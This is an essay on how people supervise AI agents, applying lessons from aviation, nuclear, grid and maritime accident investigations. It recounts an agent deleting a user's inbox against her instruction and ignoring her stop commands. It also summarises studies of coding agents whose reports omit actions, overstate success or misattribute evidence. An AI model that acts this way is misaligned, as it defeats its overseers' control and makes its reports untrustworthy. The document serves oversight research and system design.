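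Mode confusion was one of several causes. The NTSB also blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their late decision to abandon the landing, and listed fatigue as a contributing factor. Cox, another of the investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that he finds it hard to understand why nobody acted during the 28 seconds after the speed fell below its target, on a sunny day with the runway in full view. The crew could have seen that they were low and slow without knowing what mode the autothrottle was in. A supervisor of an AI agent often can't spot a problem this way, since a file that the agent is about to delete looks like any other file.

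### Changes that nobody commanded

Leveson and colleagues have listed design features that make mode confusion more likely: displays that are easy to misread, inconsistent behaviour, limits on the operator's authority, unintended side effects, weak feedback and indirect mode changes. In an indirect mode change, the system changes mode without a command to do so. This may happen because the system has reached a target or is protecting itself from a dangerous state, or because the operator did something else that also switches the mode. At San Francisco, pulling the levers back to reduce power also switched the mode to HOLD.

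The other features often make indirect changes harder to catch. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit in which pilots enter either a rate or an angle of descent on the same small display. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost alike, so a pilot who is wrong about the mode can't easily spot the mistake from the number.

Indirect changes matter most here because they make a supervisor's true belief about the agent's rules outdated. Someone who switches an agent to a looser mode might remember doing so, but a supervisor may have no action to recall after an indirect change. Current agents have several possible sources of indirect change.

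When the software compacts the agent's working record into a shorter summary, the summary can leave out an instruction. Compaction happens because of how much text the agent has read, which is unrelated to the instruction and which the supervisor may not be tracking.

A supervisor who resumes an earlier session sees the old conversation and tends to assume that the old rules still apply. Depending on the product, resuming may reset the permissions to a default, or it may bring back a permission that the supervisor granted for one task and has forgotten, and the conversation on the screen looks the same either way.

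An agent may hand part of its task to sub-agents that it starts itself. If these inherit its permissions but receive only a short description of their own job, they may have none of the instructions it was given. For example, a sub-agent might edit billing records that the supervisor told only the first agent not to touch.

Sarter and Woods found that modes are harder to track when several people can change them without each other's consent. A team that keeps its agents' settings in a shared file has the same problem, because a colleague can loosen a permission for their own work and change it for everyone.

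In STPA, each of these is a possible cause of the supervisor's unsafe command to let the agent continue when it no longer asks before deleting.

### Searching for a sequence that ends in disagreement

The computer scientist John Rushby, and Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann in their work on cockpit automation, made it possible to search for mode confusion by computer. Their approach uses state machines, each of which lists the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another.

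The analyst writes one state machine for the system and a second for the user's mental model of it. The second contains only the states the user tells apart and the events the user knows about. The analyst starts the two in matching states, feeds both the same events and records each pair of states they reach. If an event has several possible outcomes, the analyst follows every branch. The number of pairs is finite, so the search can cover all of them. Any pair in which the user expects one thing and the system will do another is a possible mode confusion, and the events that led to it show how it comes about.

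A user's mental model can be much simpler than the real machine. A pilot doesn't need to know everything the autothrottle computes, as long as the simpler model never leads to a wrong prediction about something that matters. The Asiana pilot's model had roughly one state, in which the autothrottle is on and controls the speed. That model fails when the pilot selects flight level change with a target altitude above the aircraft and then pulls the thrust levers back.

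Now take an agent that is sorting email for a supervisor who has told it to ask before deleting. A small model of the agent needs three states:

- **Asks, with room to spare:** the instruction is in the record, and the record is far from full.
- **Asks, nearly full:** the instruction is in the record, but compaction is close.
- **Acts:** the record contains no such instruction, and the agent deletes what it thinks it should.

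In the supervisor's mental model, the agent either asks first or acts without asking. That model changes only when the supervisor tells the agent to ask or to go ahead.

| Event | Agent's state | Supervisor's belief | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has given an instruction yet | Acts | It acts | Yes |
| The supervisor tells the agent to ask before deleting | Asks, with room to spare | It asks | Yes |
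| The agent reads several thousand messages | Asks, nearly full | It asks | Yes |
| The software compacts the record, and the summary omits the instruction | Acts | It asks | No |

Three agent states and two beliefs make six possible pairs. Four of them can occur, and in one of those four the belief disagrees with the agent's state. Compaction also has a branch in which the summary keeps the instruction and the agent returns to its first state without a disagreement. The search shows that the bad branch exists, but it doesn't show which branch is more likely.

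If the inbox is small, the agent never reaches the nearly full state, so compaction never happens and the two machines reach only matching pairs. A supervisor could run the agent on a small inbox a hundred times, see it ask every time, and learn nothing about the fourth row.

Designers can also use the model to compare repairs before building them. Suppose the mail software blocks every deletion until the supervisor approves it. Compaction can still remove the instruction from the record, but deletion no longer depends on the record, so the disagreement disappears. If the software instead sends the supervisor a notice after each compaction, the supervisor's belief changes to "I don't know" only once they have read it, and the agent may be deleting mail until then. Making the agent pause until the supervisor responds would prevent deletions in the meantime.

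This kind of search works well for permission settings, which are ordinary software with a limited number of states, but less well for the language model inside the agent. "Asks" is an idealisation, because an agent that has been given the instruction may still not follow it, as the Cursor user in Crane's account found. The result also depends on how accurately the analyst records the user's beliefs. An analyst who copies them from the manual will be checking the machine against a user who has read and remembered the manual.

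### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, something close to the case in the fourth row of the table seems to have happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" (Fortune, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home or office and that she could message from her phone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account on his blog, along with a description of her screenshots.

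Yue had asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had been working well on what she called her toy inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages in bulk. One of its commands carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a list to keep.

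At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. However, an AI system wrote that summary, and Yue's posts, as Willison quotes them, give no number.

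Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is plausible, since the experiment in *The Missing Boundary* deliberately produced the same sequence. But it is her own diagnosis, made within a day or so of the event, and she did not present it as complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user instead suspected standing instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already removed all of those she could find, but that she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. Neither account includes the summary that the software wrote during compaction, which would show whether her instruction had survived.

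Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored Yue's messages telling it to stop. She sent them after the deletions had begun, so an earlier summary could not have dropped them. The agent may have been running a long series of commands and would not read new messages until it finished, or it may have read them and carried on. Either way, Yue was wrong to believe that she could stop the agent from her phone. This was a second false belief about the rules, separate from her belief that it would ask first.

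She was careful enough to test the agent on an inbox that didn't matter before using it on one that did, which is more than many people do. The test gave her an accurate belief about how the agent behaved with a small inbox, and she assumed it would behave the same way with a large one. Few people would think of a larger amount of mail as a change to the rules.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

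Sarter and Woods's first remedy is to have fewer modes, though they admit that designers are under commercial pressure to add more because customers want different things. The NTSB likewise called for a simpler autoflight system after the Asiana crash. The surveys and the accident are good evidence that complexity causes confusion, but none of these studies compared a simpler cockpit with the existing one. Modes are also useful. Cox explains that Boeing introduced HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle, as they had to in older aircraft. A supervisor of agents can simplify without waiting for a designer, for example by using a single permission mode for everything that touches live data.

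Announcements are the obvious remedy for indirect mode changes, but they have the most discouraging evidence of any remedy. The 777 displayed a green box for ten seconds to announce HOLD to three pilots, and all three missed it. The eye-tracking results suggest that this was fairly ordinary. A grey line of text saying that the software has compacted the conversation will probably work no better, particularly when the supervisor is in another window. Sarter and Woods suggest announcing mode changes through sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy, and displaying what the automation has done and will do next. They presented these as ideas worth studying and said that research had barely begun. An announcement should at least tell the supervisor what is different now. "The agent may no longer have your instruction about deleting" is more useful than "Conversation compacted" because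 it gives the supervisor a reason to act.

In a read-back, one party repeats an instruction or setting aloud so that the other can catch mistakes. Airline crews do this with callouts. Asiana's procedures required the pilot to call out the change to flight level change, and he did not. The NTSB thought this was partly why the instructor, who was busy with the flaps, never noticed the selection. This is evidence that a missing callout can hurt, which is weaker than evidence that callouts work. Callouts can also fail even when they are acknowledged. In the same cockpit, the pilot flying called for the flight directors to be turned off and the instructor said "okay", but one of the two switches stayed on.

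For an agent, read-back would mean asking it which rules it is working under. The useful times to ask are after compaction, after resuming a session and before the first action that nobody can undo. Yue's agent could presumably have repeated her instruction at the beginning, when it was still in the record. If the answer leaves out the instruction, the supervisor has found a problem by asking one question. A correct answer is less informative, because it shows that the text is still there but not that the agent will obey it. The agent that acknowledged "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and then ran more commands would have passed a read-back.

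The strongest argument is for enforcing the rule outside the model. An agent that reads mail through an account without permission to delete cannot delete the mail, even if it loses all its instructions. The two-machine search also finds no sequence in which compaction leads to a deletion. The supporting cases are mostly failures of the alternative, which is to give the agent the rule as text. Yue's instruction and PocketOS's written rules both took this form, and in both cases the agent deleted the data. None of these accounts includes a comparison of losses on the same task with and without an outside block, although one may not be necessary for something as simple as a refused deletion.

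The block has drawbacks. Sarter and Woods discuss forcing functions, which stop a person from continuing until they have fixed a problem. They warn that unless such a system can detect what the user intends, it has to query almost everything and will interrupt at the wrong times. Supervisors who tire of approving requests may switch to a looser mode, which gives them another setting to keep track of. The block also depends on somebody knowing what the agent can reach, which PocketOS got wrong with its token.

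Many instructions have no equivalent software setting. A mail system can block deletions, but it has no setting for "don't promise the client a date" or "leave anything from my sister alone unless it's clearly spam". Rules like these have to stay as text. If the product allows it, a supervisor can keep them in a file that the software reloads after every compaction. The supervisor should also test them on a job long enough to trigger compaction.

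## Finding feedback that is missing, late or misleading

Yue could at least see on her phone that something was wrong. Supervisors are worse off when the screen looks normal, because nothing prompts them to step in. Official investigations of a reactor accident, a blackout and a ship's grounding describe in detail how this happens. In each case, trained people held a false belief for anywhere from an hour and a half to more than a day, even though better information was within reach. Feedback from AI agents can have the same faults, and a supervisor can test for them.

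### Three Mile Island: a light that showed the command

Just after 4:00 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough that the valve should have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it.

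At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel indicated that the power that opened a valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The valve was still open, and more than a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes.

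The leak lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a backup valve at 6:22. Accounts differ on why they did so. A representative of the reactor's manufacturer remembered asking about the backup valve in a conference call shortly after 6:00. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew couldn't think of anything else to try. In two of these three versions, the idea came from someone who had not spent the past two hours in the control room.

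Besides their false belief about the valve, the operators had a false belief about how much water was in the system. Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into one tank, and they took the high level there to mean that the whole system was nearly full. They therefore cut the flow from the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the pumps would have prevented the damage to the core, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left them alone.

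The belief that the valve had closed was wrong from the start, so looking at the light more often would not have corrected it. An interface for supervising agents has the equivalent fault when it shows a request as a completed action. For example, the screen might show "sent" once a mail service accepts an agent's request to send a message, even though the message may still be in a queue or may bounce. A stop button that changes to "stopped" as soon as someone clicks it has the same fault.

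A supervisor can test whether the interface reports outcomes or only requests by making an action fail after its request has gone through, for example by having the agent email an address known to bounce. If the interface still shows success an hour later, its ticks mean only that requests went through. To test the stop button, the supervisor can ask the agent to add the time to a file every few seconds, then press stop and check whether new times still appear. This test is worth repeating with a small program that the agent has started in the background, because stopping the agent may not stop the program.

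### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that failed silently

FirstEnergy, an electricity company in northern Ohio, relied on software that sounded an alarm when a power line or other important equipment had a problem. On 14 August 2003, the software stalled after its last valid alarm at 14:14. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the operators continued to believe their system was in good order because they had no alarms to the contrary. Three of their main transmission lines then touched overgrown trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41.

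The rest of the computer system was still collecting correct data, so the operators could have found the dead lines by searching their screens, but they had no reason to look. An alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not.

The computer support staff received automatic pages when the server running the alarms failed at 14:41 and its backup failed at 14:54. They restarted the main server, and at 15:08 its start-up checks confirmed that all the expected programs were running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. The support staff did not tell the operators about the server failures or ask them whether alarms were coming through.

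Some charts in the control room had also stopped working. The paper kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. The Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

Meanwhile, people outside the control room kept calling. AEP, a neighbouring electricity company, shared a line with FirstEnergy that had briefly disconnected at 14:27.

| Time | Information in the control room | What the operators made of it |
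|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP calls about the shared line | They have seen nothing at their end |
| 14:51 | Operators discuss AEP's call | They are concerned, but have no evidence of their own and do not pursue it |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again, with confirmation from equipment at the site | They have had no alarms, so they see no problem |
| From 15:35 | Power plants and another control centre report voltage spikes and other disturbances | Something is wrong, but probably on somebody else's system |
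| 15:42 | An operator realises that events reported by callers are not appearing on the computers | "I think we've got something seriously sick" |

FirstEnergy's operators therefore believed wrongly for about 88 minutes that the alarms were working. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the Task Force could not tell when the operator wrote it. They believed for even longer that the trouble lay elsewhere, and at 15:56 FirstEnergy was still telling a caller that AEP must have lost something major. Ten minutes later another of FirstEnergy's own lines failed, and the blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario.

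*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the organisation responsible for the grid's reliability, blames the decisions of people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow, and it did not routinely study what the loss of another line would do. But the operators also missed a chance to act because the alarms were silent. According to the Task Force's modelling, cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the line failure that set off the wider collapse.

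The regional grid coordinator, MISO, might have caught the problem, but one of its own tools was off. To fix a fault, an analyst had stopped a program that estimates the state of the grid from running automatically every five minutes. The analyst fixed the fault but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40.

Many supervisors arrange to hear from their agents only when a task finishes or something needs attention. Silence can then mean that the agent is working normally, that it has stalled, or that the alerting program has stopped running. Someone may also have muted the alerts during maintenance, as the analyst at MISO did.

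A supervisor can test this by freezing an agent in the middle of a harmless task and checking whether the screen looks different from when the agent is idle. The supervisor should then shut down the monitoring program while an agent is working and time how long a warning takes to arrive. After restarting the monitor, the supervisor should set off a real alert and check that it reaches them, because confirmation that the program was running did not help FirstEnergy's support staff.

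### The *Royal Majesty*: a position display that went on looking normal

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose within about an hour. The receiver lost its satellite signal at 12:52, recovered it briefly and lost it for good at about 13:11.

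The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and compass heading since the last known point. Dead reckoning did not account for the wind and sea, which were slowly pushing the ship to the west-southwest. The map on the bridge kept showing the ship on its planned route, and by the next evening it was about 17 miles off course.

The receiver had signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, and none of the officers noticed. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot came from a different manufacturer, which had not programmed it to check for that mark. The main display therefore switched from satellite positions to estimates without any visible change.

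The officers had two checks that looked independent. An alarm compared the receiver's position with one the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning, and sounded if the two were more than 200 metres apart. Once the cable had come loose, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed almost perfectly. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver.

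A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB found no evidence that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far the ship had drifted. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the systems. The depth sounder's alarm might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at zero, the harbour setting.

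At about 22:20 on 10 June, the ship swerved unexpectedly. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar at a longer range and saw the island of Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship ran aground at 22:25 before the helmsman could respond. The false belief had lasted about 33 hours, calculated from the times in the NTSB's report, although the report gives the figure as more than 34. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

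An agent's status panel can do much the same if, after the connection breaks, it keeps showing the last data it received. It may also replace missing data with an estimate, like a progress bar that advances with elapsed time.

Supervisors can test a status panel by cutting its connection while an agent continues a practice job. If the agent is copying records, the supervisor can count the records in the new database and compare the total with the number on the panel. The difference shows how wrong the panel can be, and the time until the panel visibly changes shows how long a supervisor could keep trusting it.

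### Why people explained the warnings away

People in all three accidents had evidence against what they believed. At Three Mile Island, the pipe leading from the relief valve was hot. According to an emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open valve. But the operators knew that the pipe usually ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor remembered readings of around 200°F. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but he recalled seeing about 230°F that morning and attributed it to heat left over from when the valve had opened.

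Both explanations were plausible. Someone who is confident of a belief can usually find an innocent explanation for one odd reading, and then for the next. If they judge each reading separately, they may never ask how likely all of those explanations are to be true together. The belief also affects which source they doubt, as when FirstEnergy's operators trusted their silent alarms over the callers.

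Dismissing the caller can be the right decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AEP's call alone would make an operator 90% sure that a line had disconnected, and that a working alarm system misses one disconnection in a hundred and never gives a false alarm. If the operator is certain that the alarms are working and none has sounded, the probability of a disconnection falls to about 8%.

Now suppose the operator allows a 5% chance that the alarms have failed. After the same silence, the probability of a disconnection is about 35%, and the probability that the alarms have failed rises from 5% to about 33%, because a failed alarm system would explain both the call and the silence. An operator who is certain that the alarms work can't learn of a failure from any number of calls. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, so some doubt would have been justified.

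This account fits the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* well. He told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The NTSB also cites research showing that people making a diagnosis tend to favour the most conspicuous information, which on that bridge was the map.

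Other parts of the accidents fit this pattern less well. When an alarm at Three Mile Island signalled water collecting under the reactor at 4:11 am, the operators had no innocent explanation for it, but they still failed to recognise it as a sign of a leak. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found their training deficient. They were also dealing with more than 100 alarms, and the printer that recorded the alarms was running over an hour late.

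At FirstEnergy, different people took the calls, and someone who hears about only one odd event can easily dismiss it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force considered the operators' failure to share information the most critical reason for the delay in connecting the clues. The operators kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall. AEP was right about the line, but a minute after FirstEnergy's second denial, it decided to treat its own equipment's readings as a "fluke".

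The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer saw very little evidence that contradicted what he believed. He expected a buoy at a certain time, bearing and distance, and the radar showed an object there. The object was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the one he expected, that marked a wreck. He could have found this out by looking at the buoy, but the setting sun was in the way and he saw no need.

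Telling supervisors to keep an open mind would therefore help with only part of the problem. It would be more useful for them to check both the claim and the display whenever the two conflict. If a colleague says that an agent has changed the wrong file and the panel shows nothing unusual, the supervisor should open the file. FirstEnergy's operators could have made a similar check at 14:32 by looking up the latest status of their equipment and asking why they had received no alarm.

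### Repairing the feedback

Designers can fix a light like the one at Three Mile Island by having it show the measured result of a command. When an agent writes a record to a database, for example, the software can read the record back and show a tick only if it is there. This requires an extra query for each action, and some results take time. An email can bounce hours later, so the most accurate status at first may be "accepted, delivery unknown". Measuring the result is also not enough if people distrust the measurement. At Three Mile Island, the open valve heated the drain pipe, but the operators explained the high temperature away.

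A silent monitor needs to send a heartbeat, which is a regular signal to a separate program that warns the supervisor if the signals stop. With a signal every five minutes and a warning after two missed signals, a monitor could be down for about ten minutes before the supervisor was warned, compared with 88 minutes at FirstEnergy. The warning has to go to the person who relies on the monitor. At FirstEnergy, the automatic pages went only to the support staff.

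The heartbeat should also show that the monitor works, since a frozen alarm program may still count as running. A better heartbeat is a dummy alert sent along the same route as a real one, with the separate program checking that it arrives. The supervisor then hears only about dummy alerts that go missing. Brief network faults will cause some false warnings, and someone has to maintain the separate program.

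It is easy to show the age of data, but also easy to show the wrong age. On the *Royal Majesty*, the receiver kept calculating new positions, so a label reading "updated one second ago" would have been true but useless to the officers, who needed to know how long it had been since the last satellite fix. Likewise, an agent's panel should show when the software last read the database rather than when the screen last refreshed, which will always look recent. The supervisor must also know how old is too old. Ten minutes may be fine for a long copying job but much too long for an agent that can delete things.

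After the grounding, the NTSB recommended that ships' navigation systems compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree, and judged that such a comparison might have prevented the accident. Leveson warns, however, that a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once (a common-mode failure). Before relying on two sources, a supervisor should trace each one back to what it measures. Two dashboards that read the same stored copy are one source, and so are an agent's report and a second AI agent that has read only that report.

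When two independent sources disagree, a quick direct check is usually better than discussing which is more reliable. At 15:09 on the day of the blackout, an engineer at MISO suspected that a line in southern Ohio was out of service. An operator mistakenly said that it was working, so the engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to make the grid program run on that assumption. A phone call to the neighbouring coordinator settled the question.

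The NTSB also wanted critical alarms to keep sounding until someone silences them. That would probably have exposed the loose cable on the first afternoon, but applying the rule to every alarm would work poorly in a control room where 100 are going off. An agent's supervisor should probably reserve persistent alarms for an irreversible action or a monitor that has stopped working.

The evidence for all these repairs is mostly investigators' judgements about what would have helped. None of the three investigations ran a trial with and without the repair, and accident reports don't show how often a new warning would be a false alarm. The tests on a supervisor's own set-up can partly fill that gap by showing whether a particular warning arrives and how long it takes.

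Most agents can also be set to pause automatically when the heartbeat stops. FirstEnergy's operators could not pause the grid while they repaired their monitor. When they finally learned that their alarms had failed, they discussed a full restart of the computer system with the support staff, but decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and they would have had even fewer tools during the restart. The drawback of an automatic pause is that a fault in the monitor interrupts the agent's work. The pause also has to come at a safe point, since a half-finished change to a database can do harm.

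## Checking the agent's report against the record of what it did

An engineer can rewire a panel light to show a valve's actual position instead of the commanded one. An agent's reports are harder to fix because the agent writes a new one each time and the contents vary.

A report can mislead a supervisor by stating something false or by leaving something out, and these faults need different checks. A supervisor can check a statement against the action log, which the agent does not write. An omission leaves no statement to check, so the supervisor has to start from the log, or from a question, and work out what the report should have contained.

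### What reports leave out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured omission by testing how well a language model could answer the same questions from different amounts of material. They gave coding agents 37 software repair tasks, each in four stages: investigate the problem without changing any code, fix it, run the tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, the model picked facts out of the full record, such as a failed attempt or an assumption, and wrote a question and a reference answer about each. It then tried to answer the questions from one set of material at a time, without seeing the reference answers, and a separate judging step marked its attempts.

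| What the reader had | Average score on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything a person could scroll back through in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including tool results and the agent's written reasoning | 92.7% |

The last score is high partly because the questions came from the full record. The gap of about 41 points between the reports and the record is more informative. One agent, working on the web framework Django, noticed that some sites with customised user accounts could return a server error if a user changed their password and then used another device, but its reports did not convey this. A reader with the full record explained the risk correctly in all three attempts, while a reader with only the reports failed each time.

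The problem was much the same when the work succeeded. In 30 of the tasks, the finished repair passed tests the agent had never seen. At the end of those tasks, readers scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record, even though the agent had just been told to assess the remaining risk.

Two people examined 195 facts that readers had failed to recover, and estimated that in 55% to 59% of such cases the report mentioned the event but gave too little detail to answer the question. Scores did not improve when Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of the event to such reports. Adding evidence raised scores by about 19 points more than the mention did, although the researchers could see the correct answers when they selected it. A sentence like "I ran into some test issues along the way" is therefore of little use to a supervisor, who still doesn't know which tests failed or whether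 the agent fixed the cause.

All the readers in this experiment were language models. A model reads all 25,000 characters of terminal output, which a supervisor returning from a meeting may not do, so 73.6% measures what is available in the output rather than what people learn from it. The questions may also have covered details that no supervisor needs, such as the name of a temporary script. When two models labelled a sample of the questions for relevance to supervision, the gap was still 36 points on those that both labelled relevant. A separate set of questions, written, answered and marked by a different model, gave a gap of 40 points on the same work. The tasks were all in Python and were easier than the larger pool they came from.

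Removing the agent's written reasoning from the full record lowered the score only to 89.0%. That reasoning may also become less informative, since models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, as Transformer reported of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Measuring omission and drift towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects rather than on set tasks. For each session they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of what it did, and its final message to the developer, which they treated as its report. They sorted the steps in all three into six types, including reading, writing and executing.

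Their measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim matches ÷ all logged actions)

They also calculated a "repair" index, which is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

Repair = (LCS of report and plan ÷ steps in report) − (LCS of report and log ÷ steps in report)

LCS stands for longest common subsequence. Here it means the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both sequences in the same order, even if other steps come between them.

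Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. Instead, it runs the tests first, sees them fail, reads six files, makes three edits and stops. It then reports, "I fixed the bug and ran the tests." The report's two claims match two of the ten actions in the log, so omission is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The report describes a write followed by an execute. The plan has both steps in that order, which gives 2/2. In the log, the only execute comes before the writes, so the longest common subsequence has one step, which gives 1/2. Repair is therefore 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5.

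Both claims in this report match something the agent did, but a developer would naturally take them to mean that the agent had tested the repaired code, which it had not.

Average omission across the real sessions was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The method matches each claim to at most one action, and the median session had 59 actions while the median report had four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 0.93, however well the agent chooses them. Many of the unmentioned actions are probably searches and file reads that no supervisor would want in a summary. The average therefore shows how condensed the reports are, but it is little help in judging whether they leave out anything important.

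More worryingly, a short report was almost no indication of bad work. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The repair index had a median of zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, and reports from the agents that departed most did tend to resemble the plan more. Part of this rise follows from the formula. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the index cannot be above zero. The formula does not require a positive index when an agent abandons its plan, so the positive values in those cases are more informative.

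Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim that agents intend this or that the reports are wrong about outcomes. The danger is that a supervisor will approve a plan, later read a matching report, and treat the match as confirmation, even though the same agent wrote both.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone. Its score of 0.202 is not comparable with the 52.0% that Xu and colleagues found, because the two scores measure different things. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used F1, which combines the share of the reader's answers that are right with the share of all the actions that the reader found. In the example above, a reader who correctly listed one write and one execute out of ten actions would score 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or 0.33, despite making no mistakes. With 59 actions, the score would be lower. Xu and colleagues asked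 only about selected facts, and their readers had the reports from every stage so far, some of which answered direct requests for test results and risks. Neither score measures the proportion of the work that a human supervisor would learn about.

Omitting an obstacle from a report is more serious than omitting a file search. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The new models did about as well as the old one on most of the other alignment tests, so a supervisor who had learned that their agent reliably reported obstacles could have been left with an outdated belief by an upgrade that otherwise seemed harmless.

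### What reports get wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work that came before them. It counts a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record could support. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more.

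To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
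| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. They cover only the false claims that somebody caught. A user soon notices a feature that doesn't work but may never count the to-do items, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the false claims that nobody catches.

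Most of these agents had done real work. The one that wrote "Done" had merged the changes, and 225 tests had passed. A supervisor who checked only that the tests had run would have accepted work that was never delivered. In another case, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the line of output that showed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", although the program can print that line even when it has found errors.

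In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This is a share of complaints, not of reports, so it doesn't conflict with the 37.24%, and it excludes false claims that no developer noticed. Among the few episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3%, and the developer had to push back first in 91%.

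Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share about inaccurate reports grew. When Tang and colleagues looked at code-editor agents and command-line agents separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either group. Command-line agents drew more complaints of this kind and made up more of the later data, which may explain some of the overall rise. The trend therefore does not establish that agents were getting better at coding but no better at describing their work.

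Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, Yang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all used SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from developers who agreed to log their work publicly, although Tang and colleagues also used a second source. Yang and colleagues also used Tang and colleagues' annotations as the starting point for finding their 339 claims. The agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate samples.

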